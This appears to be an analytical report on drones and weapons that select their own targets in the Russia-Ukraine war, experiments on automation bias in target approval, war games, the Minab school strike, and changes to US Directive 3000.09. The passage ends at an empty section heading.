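The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have selected a target after launch. Bondar adds that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for finding objects in images. Operators might have loaded a target before launch, but a drone with a trained detector and no communication link was most likely built to select its own targets. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

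How well the V2U recognises objects is less clear. Calibre Defence says the capability depends on effective training of its models. Bondar writes that the drone recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a class.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 1 July 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya drone had attacked a Ukrainian site without a pilot. The Russian outlet Lenta.ru relayed his claim in *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026). Two days later he said that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale around Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors did not work against them, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). The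 detectors presumably pick up radio signals that a drone without a pilot does not need to send.

On 6 July, a drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that a New York Times investigation found an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to The Insider's account of the same investigation, operators had directed the drone to this petrol station, and it selected a target by itself in the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

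*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and that investigators could read the object-recognition code because the software was unencrypted. This is much stronger evidence than the UN experts published about the Kargu-2 in Libya. Investigators may not often be able to read a drone's code. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its own drones to stop Russia from copying it, which would also make it harder for outsiders to establish what a Ukrainian drone was programmed to find. The account of the strike still depends largely on Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the drone.

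The operators chose a civilian petrol station, the software chose an object inside it, and the explosion killed three people nearby. Katola's title could give the impression that the software chose to kill them. Human control over target selection had shrunk from choosing a particular object to choosing a place and a type of object.

If the drone had no link to its operators, like the autonomous Molniyas that Beskrestnov described, nobody could have called it off when it headed for the building. The operators probably wouldn't have done so anyway, given what they had sent it to attack.

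Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Whether they were the first depends on what happened at Velykyi Burluk a year earlier. The strike is more useful as evidence of how quickly a weapon can change. In April 2026, Bondar described the mass-produced Molniya as unable to classify what it attacked, but by July at least one Molniya could.

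### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have been the first country to kill soldiers with fully autonomous drones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) lists an article by Matthew Sparkes, published in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. Sparkes's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

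SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they switched to a "Terminator mode" and searched for targets. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). A crew later flew a piloted drone over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

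The whole account of the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, though Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* treats it as settled. Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs humans only at the last step. The embassy event makes it less likely that he invented the account outright, but it doesn't verify the details.

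Nobody saw the drones attack, and on an active front another weapon could have killed the soldiers or destroyed the truck before the piloted drone arrived. The date is also uncertain. SOFX reports that the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the fighting around Bakhmut in 2023 better than mid-2024, when Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or the "two years" may be approximate.

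Even if the account is accurate, ten drones hit three targets at most. One academic cited by Tom's Hardware inferred that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective. That is a guess, but the accounts describe a one-off test. An army under heavy pressure to remove people from target selection would probably have repeated a successful test, so the software of the time may not have been good enough.

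Roman Svitan, a military expert and flight instructor interviewed for Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, says "Terminator" is software, not a type of drone. He says it takes over when a drone loses its link far enough forward to pose no risk to Ukrainian troops. Kokhanovskyy's drones apparently switched over as planned, whether or not anyone was jamming them. In Svitan's version, Russian jamming would determine when a person stops selecting the target.

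### Budanov's "surprise" and the long-range drones

Kyrylo Budanov, the head of President Zelensky's office, told the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April 2026 that AI-controlled drones would soon be a "present" for the Russians (Mazurenko, 2026, *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians*). UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying Ukraine already had systems "capable of independently identifying targets and maneuvering". According to RBC-Ukraine, he spoke of prototypes the following month. He did not say that anyone had used them in combat or that they would attack without approval.

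According to the Office of the President of Ukraine, he thought both armies had reached the limit of their present technology and that more drones of the same kind would not solve the problem. He wanted AI, but also new ways of transmitting control signals. A better signal would keep pilots in control, so he seems to have worried at least as much about drones losing their control links as about slow decisions.

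In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes how its long-range "middle-strike" drones find and attack targets. An operator first flies the drone to a target grid, a designated area on the map. Software then takes over navigation and targeting. It looks for military equipment, uses shape, surface texture and heat to rule out decoys, marks a valid target and steers the drone into a dive.

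The description doesn't mention anyone confirming the target. If it is complete, the ministry has publicly described an autonomous weapon system as the Pentagon defines one. But the ministry may have left out an operator's confirming click because it seemed too obvious to mention. The Russians have painted zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the target recognition, which suggests it works well enough to worry them. Supply roads also carry civilian traffic, and in those conditions more than a third of the vehicles the hypothetical software marked were the wrong ones.

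Soldiers make similar claims about smaller drones. In March 2026, members of the Khartiia Brigade said that AI helps their Bumblebee drones distinguish a particular target, lock on and hit it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that developers acknowledge some systems can already attack soldiers without human input. "I think we created the monster," one developer said. These claims describe what the drones can do, which is weaker evidence than an account of an attack.

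In May 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that a mothership drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres could find and strike targets autonomously and had passed battlefield tests. The Institute for the Study of War considered the mothership's degree of autonomy unclear.

### The sceptics

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Yet its paper repeats a report of a Russian drone, evidently the V2U, that selects targets without an operator's authorisation. It also repeats Beskrestnov's estimate of 30 to 50 launches a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. Bondar cites about 400 Lancet launches in September 2025, so if Beskrestnov's estimate was right, the V2U was not rare. Either he counted too many launches, or pilots flew many of the drones by hand.

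Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the institute, later told Euromaidan Press that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". The outlet reached the same conclusion after more than a dozen interviews. But one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus", said both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. Part of the disagreement is about reliability. A drone that often picks the wrong target may not count as a working autonomous weapon, even though no person picked the target.

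The same distinction helps reconcile two statements in a 2026 CSIS paper, that no one had fielded end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U was fully autonomous. Bondar, who co-wrote the paper, says in her longer study that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge" but not comprehensive autonomy. The V2U could take over target selection from a person without planning a whole mission. The sceptics are probably right that dependable, general autonomy did not exist, but this doesn't refute the narrower claims that some drones picked their own targets.

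In the table, "documented" means there is physical evidence or an official technical description. "Plausible" means someone in a position to know has made the claim, or recovered parts point to it, but the evidence is not conclusive. "Unsupported" means there is no direct evidence.

| Weapon | Software recognises types of target | Software selected a target in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout, 2023 | Documented | Plausible |
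| Lancet, 2023 | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Drones near Chasiv Yar, around 2024 | Plausible | Plausible |
| V2U, 2025 | Documented | Plausible; likely for those without modems |
| Ukrainian mothership drone, 2025 | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Budanov's prototypes, 2026 | Plausible | Unsupported |
| Ukrainian middle-strike drones, 2026 | Documented | Plausible |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Documented | Documented, at a place people chose |

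### Swarms and their crews

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one person can in principle direct many. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that coordinates drones in this way. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces had used it in over a hundred swarm missions by September 2025. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports more than 100,000 missions since April 2024 for Swarmer's technology as a whole, but this probably includes many flights that were not swarms.

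Swarmer's software had been tested with up to 25 drones, but a typical deployment in 2025 used one scout and two bombers. A human operator set the zone, ordered strikes on targets seen in the scout's video and could abort, while the software chose which bomber would attack and when. The crew also included a planner and a navigator, so three people ran three drones. This saves labour compared with the three to six people CSIS counts for one FPV strike.

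Russia's V2Us reportedly fly in groups of up to seven, with wings painted in different colours. Beskrestnov thinks the colours help them recognise one another and keep formation. Bondar says this fits their behaviour but acknowledges that it is an inference. Early V2Us could also have communicated through their modems. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted a combat aircraft that would manage up to ten small drones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded it.

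"Walrus" expects autonomy to ease Ukraine's shortage of operators by letting one person control strikes on several targets at once. If drones like the later V2Us find their own targets, nobody supervises them after launch, so the number of weapons per operator is no longer a useful measure of human control.

### Ukraine's rule and Russia's practice

Ukraine's stated policy is that people decide whether to attack. CSIS's earlier study found that this was also the practice, although the military's long-term aim was to automate everything except that decision. The exact rule is unclear. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian factories install by the tens of thousands. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which is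 more plausible.

A ban on targeting humans would allow a drone to select trucks, even with a driver inside, but it would not allow Kokhanovskyy's test as he describes it. Officials at the event where he spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If the test took place, it came about two years before officials publicly discussed changing the rule. That order fits the competition argument, in which practice changes before the rules do, though one secret test is a small change in practice.

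Ukraine also has a reason for restraint that Russia lacks because, as Smith points out, mistakes over Ukrainian territory mostly kill Ukrainians. Some soldiers are uneasy too. When asked whether AI drones would fight without operators, the commander Mykola Volokhov spoke of avoiding what happened in "Dune" and "Terminator" (Объектив, *Чтоб не случилось то, что в «Дюне» и «Терминаторе»*, 2026).

Russia seems less constrained. Bondar writes that it has kept developing and deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties, and that its government deliberately regulates AI lightly. But people still select the targets for most of the Russian weapons she and the Institute for the Study of War describe, including the Lancet and the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in 2025. Cost may be part of the reason, since a Jetson Orin is expensive for a drone that originally cost $300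 and flies only once.

### Whether one side copied the other

The clearest case of copying is in terminal guidance. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Fedorov announced in February 2024 that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent of the Lancet with machine vision. For target selection, it is more likely that the two sides worked in parallel. Russian cadets displayed what appears to have been the V2U in Kazan in September 2024, but the supposed test near Chasiv Yar stayed secret until 2026, so the V2U can't have been a response to it unless Russian intelligence found out. Both armies faced jamming and could get the same commercial computers and open-source networks, which is enough to explain why their weapons are similar.

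Rivalry is more visible in the arguments people make for autonomy. Euromaidan Press reported that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warned that whichever side achieved a breakthrough in AI first might gain an insurmountable advantage in an era of autonomous warfare beginning around 2027. This is an argument for winning a race, but not explicitly for dropping human approval because Russia has. CSIS comes closer to making that second argument, though for the United States. It argues in a 2026 paper that Russia is learning from every attack by its autonomous drones and that the American military must start experimenting during training and exercises, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

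## Experiments and war games on speed and human approval

Ukraine's stated policy leaves the decision to attack with a person, but an operator who approves every box the software draws in effect lets it select the targets. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* when they reject its good advice.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

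In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly obscured picture in each.

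In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was correct.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch on an AI's advice, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong switched in over 25 percent of AI rounds, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

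These differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most had little to lose by taking advice. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field software that inaccurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often a drone crew would.

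### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which looking carefully at the picture was enough to catch a mistake.

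| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was untested, while the civilians' switching rate barely differed.

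Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The number of trials makes this doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, that should be only about half of the trials with advice. But 236 cadets each doing five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. Many of the supposed rejections therefore probably came from cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

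The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, had passed a selective admissions process, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar.

### Students at screens and crews at the front

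Horowitz and Kahn defended testing civilians partly because they saw no reason the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft would do the task differently. The cadets' results weaken that argument. Cadets are also an imperfect substitute, because they are future officers, whereas a Ukrainian drone pilot may have had five weeks of basic training. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and more experienced officers.

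The task was also much simpler than a crew's. Participants looked at still pictures, were not under fire, and finished in a median of about 12 minutes, including the questionnaire. A pilot watches shaky video, knows something about the area, and may use the same software hundreds of times.

That experience could raise or lower trust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust AI more after they have seen it fail, which fits the Ukrainian crew in 2025 that switched on its targeting software only after the first hit. Better software could cause the opposite problem, too much trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If so, human checks would weaken as the software improves, much as in Hendrycks's scenario. A short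 survey can't detect a change that takes months.

Trained crews in combat have wrongly trusted automated systems and have also wrongly overruled them. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the automated identification failed in the Patriot friendly-fire accidents of 2003, which killed three people, and the crews' established practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

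### Less time and more drones

Horowitz and Kahn take it as established that time pressure makes people rely more on automation, so they did not test it separately. In their harder rounds, participants switched their answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

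Both experiments showed one aircraft at a time. An operator who supervises several munitions has to divide their attention among them, and a simple queue model illustrates how this could affect the quality of approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that each munition requests approval at random moments, every five minutes on average, and the operator spends s = 10 seconds on each request. If the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review begins is ρs / (2(1 − ρ)).

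| Munitions per operator | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 2.5 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 10 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

In this example, controlling ten munitions, the number WB Group claims one person can handle, appears manageable. As more are added, waits start to grow quite suddenly. With 27, the average wait is 45 seconds if the operator spends ten seconds on each request, and about two seconds if the operator spends five. The faster operator still approves every strike, but spends half as long considering each one. A coordinated attack would be harder to manage because the requests would arrive together. If ten came at once and each took ten seconds, the last would wait 90 seconds.

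Officers' opinions suggest that they would be reluctant to hand lethal decisions to AI. The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but, on balance, disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which American military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". However, none of the seven statements about AI put to the cadets mentioned killing, and officers who favour careful oversight can still skim the requests when 27 munitions are overhead.

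### Machines against machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, used a war game to explore what happens when both sides' weapons act at machine speed. Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

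The fighting escalated until people died, though Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. The first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines escalated in ways that the players didn't expect and couldn't manage. RAND attributes some of this inadvertent escalation to the systems' speed, and suggests that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

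The players also chose different autonomy settings for their systems to signal resolve. This is a reason other than speed to give up human control, because a threat may be more convincing if the rival believes that nobody will hesitate before carrying it out.

RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games. One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. The result also depends on how the designers thought the machines would behave. To learn whether speed caused the escalation, researchers would have to compare many runs of the same crisis, with and without human approval. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for games of this kind, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistical tests.

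CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023, designed as a randomised trial, in which the level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategies. This is compatible with RAND's findings, because CSIS studied how people respond when they are unsure how far a rival has adopted AI, while RAND studied machines that could escalate by themselves.

Drone crews make decisions at a much lower level than the players in either of these games. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes games closer to that level, in which ground forces used remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. But its main conclusions are about wargaming methods, including that designers can build AI into tactical games and that these games could help engineers and soldiers agree on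 realistic requirements.

### The school in Minab

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is a real case of people approving targets at high speed, although it involved cruise missiles rather than drones. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, a 20-person team using Maven had performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff.

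On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had earlier reported at least 175 deaths. According to satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times, the school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had been inside the compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016.

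American responsibility for the strike is well supported, although the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame by July (Associated Press, 2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said the military's own damage assessments pointed to the United States within a week.

How the school became a target is less certain, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed sources. According to EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg report, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted the software's recommendations too much. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst had flagged changes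 at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems weren't connected. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency".

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people and outdated data. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since software can recommend a target based on an old label and a person can then approve it. The sources disagree more clearly about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which worked with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points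 of interest.

No public evidence shows that software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had told NOTUS in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that Congress did not know enough to say whether a person always approves strikes. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

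On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a House hearing on military AI more broadly, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Defense Department. One worked for Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned on human control of force for more than a decade. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) had reported a similar warning in June from more than 200 groups and advocates, who feared that human approval would become "rubber-stamping".

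Several sources support what the witnesses said about speed, agreeing that Maven cut hours of work to minutes. It is harder to establish whether people had too little time to check the targets, because no published account shows how long reviewers spent on each one. At ten minutes per target, 20 people could check 1,000 targets between them in a little over eight hours. An army may want to strike many places at once for surprise, but the school was a fixed target, so checking could have continued for another day without losing it. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. The case is therefore better evidence that an organisation can choose speed over checking than that an enemy's speed forces it to.

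### What could restore judgement

Careful reviewers might also have approved the school as a target. Semafor points out that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. Participants in the harder aircraft rounds were in much the same position, because the picture hid a distinguishing feature and they could not check the advice by looking. Training can teach people to question a machine, but they also need information to check its advice against.

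Research on interface design supports this. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An interface could, for example, show the date of the latest picture and require the reviewer to open it before the approval button works. This would slow approval, and an army in a hurry might not accept the delay.

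A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike but also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI for verification could work if the second program examines new pictures, but not if it relies on the same outdated records.

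Commanders can also weaken human approval through the rules they set. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong, and that the targeting errors reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. An operator who follows such a rule isn't showing automation bias, and better training would not remove the problem.

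It is especially hard for a drone pilot to check the software's analysis independently, because the pilot usually sees only the video that the software analysed. A second drone could provide another view of the target, but it would need someone to fly it.

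## United States rules on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. It mostly determines which weapons can be built through the ordinary approval process and which also need the consent of three senior officials. The main text is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, amended in 2017 only to update titles and references, and replaced in January 2023. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. These texts show what officials were willing to permit, but the Pentagon publishes very little about what crews did with that permission.

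### What "human judgment" requires

Both versions of the directive require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for members of Congress, that judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and nobody has to control the weapon by hand. The guide rejects both the common reading that a human must stay in the loop and some news reports' description of the directive as a ban. It quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right amount of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

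A commander who sends a munition to destroy any enemy radar in a certain valley within the next hour has exercised judgement in this sense, even without seeing the radars. The officials who review the weapon decide whether that is appropriate, so the phrase sets no minimum that an outsider could check. The directive is more concrete about the controls, which must give operators clear feedback on the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

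The directive describes how to obtain approval for an offensive, fully autonomous weapon but does not indicate whether anyone has received it. Just Security therefore goes too far in reading the directive as not currently authorising any such weapon. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed one, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing these weapons.

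### The 2012 and 2023 versions compared

The Department of Defense kept the phrase about human judgement in 2023 but changed several of the clauses around it.

| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | The time the commander intended | The time, area and other conditions the commander intended |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A particular group, never a general class or a model of tank |
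| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not choose a new target | No separate rule |
| Senior reviewers | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman |
| Supervised defence that needs no senior review | Staffed bases and crewed platforms | Also unmanned vehicles and vessels |
| Waiver for urgent need | Excludes the legal review | No such exclusion |

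The Pentagon also removed the word "human" from its definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition covered weapons that could select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", and the 2023 version changed the last words to "an operator". The change makes no practical difference, since both glossaries define an operator as a person, which excludes software. The Congressional Research Service was still quoting the older wording in March 2026.

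Some changes made the rules stricter. The 2012 version let semi-autonomous weapons attack a "specific target group" without explaining how specific the group had to be, and the 2023 glossary ruled out the broadest interpretations. The new limit on area matters most for loitering munitions. A weapon that cannot stay within the limits must break off the attack or request input from an operator. But the limits depend on what the commander intended, so a nine-hour search over a whole province could comply.

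The 2023 version is also stricter about software. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. A modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous also needs senior review. Russia's Molniya attack drone apparently gained the ability to recognise propane tanks within a few months in 2026. An American programme making the same change to an offensive weapon would need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding.

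The rules are less clear about weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The directive's main text requires a senior review for them, which would seem to cover a drone whose crew always leaves the autonomous mode off. But in a flow chart in the same directive, the question is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. A programme manager who relied on the chart could conclude that the drone needs no senior review.

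### The missing sentence on jamming

The most relevant change for drones is that the Pentagon dropped a sentence from the 2012 version. That sentence required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not pick a new target if its communications failed, though it could still attack one that an authorised person had already selected. This allowed terminal guidance but excluded software like Ukraine's "Terminator", at least as Roman Svitan described it.

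The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence restricting drones that select their own targets, and it came out when jamming in Ukraine was giving armies a reason to want them. The omission changes little in law, because the 2012 rules already let senior officials approve a weapon outside the standard categories, including one that picked its own targets after losing its link. Under the 2023 rules, a drone with such a mode counts as autonomous and normally needs the same kind of approval. The directive also lists lost communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures.

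Even so, the old sentence gave engineers a plain instruction for the situation in which an army gains most from letting a drone choose its targets. Engineers now have to work out the requirement from the definitions.

### Exemptions for defence and urgent need

An exemption dating from 2012 is the clearest case of the directive giving a weapon more freedom because of the need for speed. A supervised autonomous weapon needs no senior review if it defends a staffed base or a crewed platform against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve more incoming weapons than the defenders could otherwise handle. The Phalanx gun on a warship fits this description. The 2012 version did not let such weapons select humans as targets, and the 2023 version limits them to targeting materiel (equipment). Neither wording clearly protects the crew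 of an attacking aircraft, since the target would be the aircraft.

The Pentagon widened this exemption in 2023. The weapon may now be part of a network and stand some distance from the base it protects. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels during operations, and it does not require the attack to be time-critical or very large. Its purpose cannot be to save a crew's lives, because there is no crew on board, but the change suits a force that expects to deploy large numbers of unmanned boats and aircraft.

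The rules for urgent cases also became looser, at least on paper. In both versions of the directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let the waiver remove the legal review, and the 2023 version omits that condition. But a separate paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies one of these weapons, and the waiver does not extend to that paragraph. An urgent waiver therefore removes only the need for the three senior officials' approval and the checks that go with it.

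The table shows which kinds of drone used by Ukraine and Russia would need additional approval under the directive, although the directive does not bind either country. "Ordinary" means the normal process for buying weapons, and "senior" means that three officials must also give their approval.

| Hypothetical American weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone flown by hand to impact | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |
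| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Supervised interceptor that picks incoming drones near a staffed base during a mass attack | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| The same interceptor guarding an unmanned boat | Senior | Ordinary |
| Drone that searches a road for any military truck | Senior | Senior |
| Drone that picks its own target only after losing its link | Senior | Senior |

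The first row depends on treating an FPV drone as a munition that an operator guides manually, which both versions exclude. The third depends on a person watching the interceptor and being able to stop it. Only one of the six weapons changes category, and it is defensive, so the 2023 rewrite did not greatly relax the rules for attack drones.

### Officials and critics on the 2023 version

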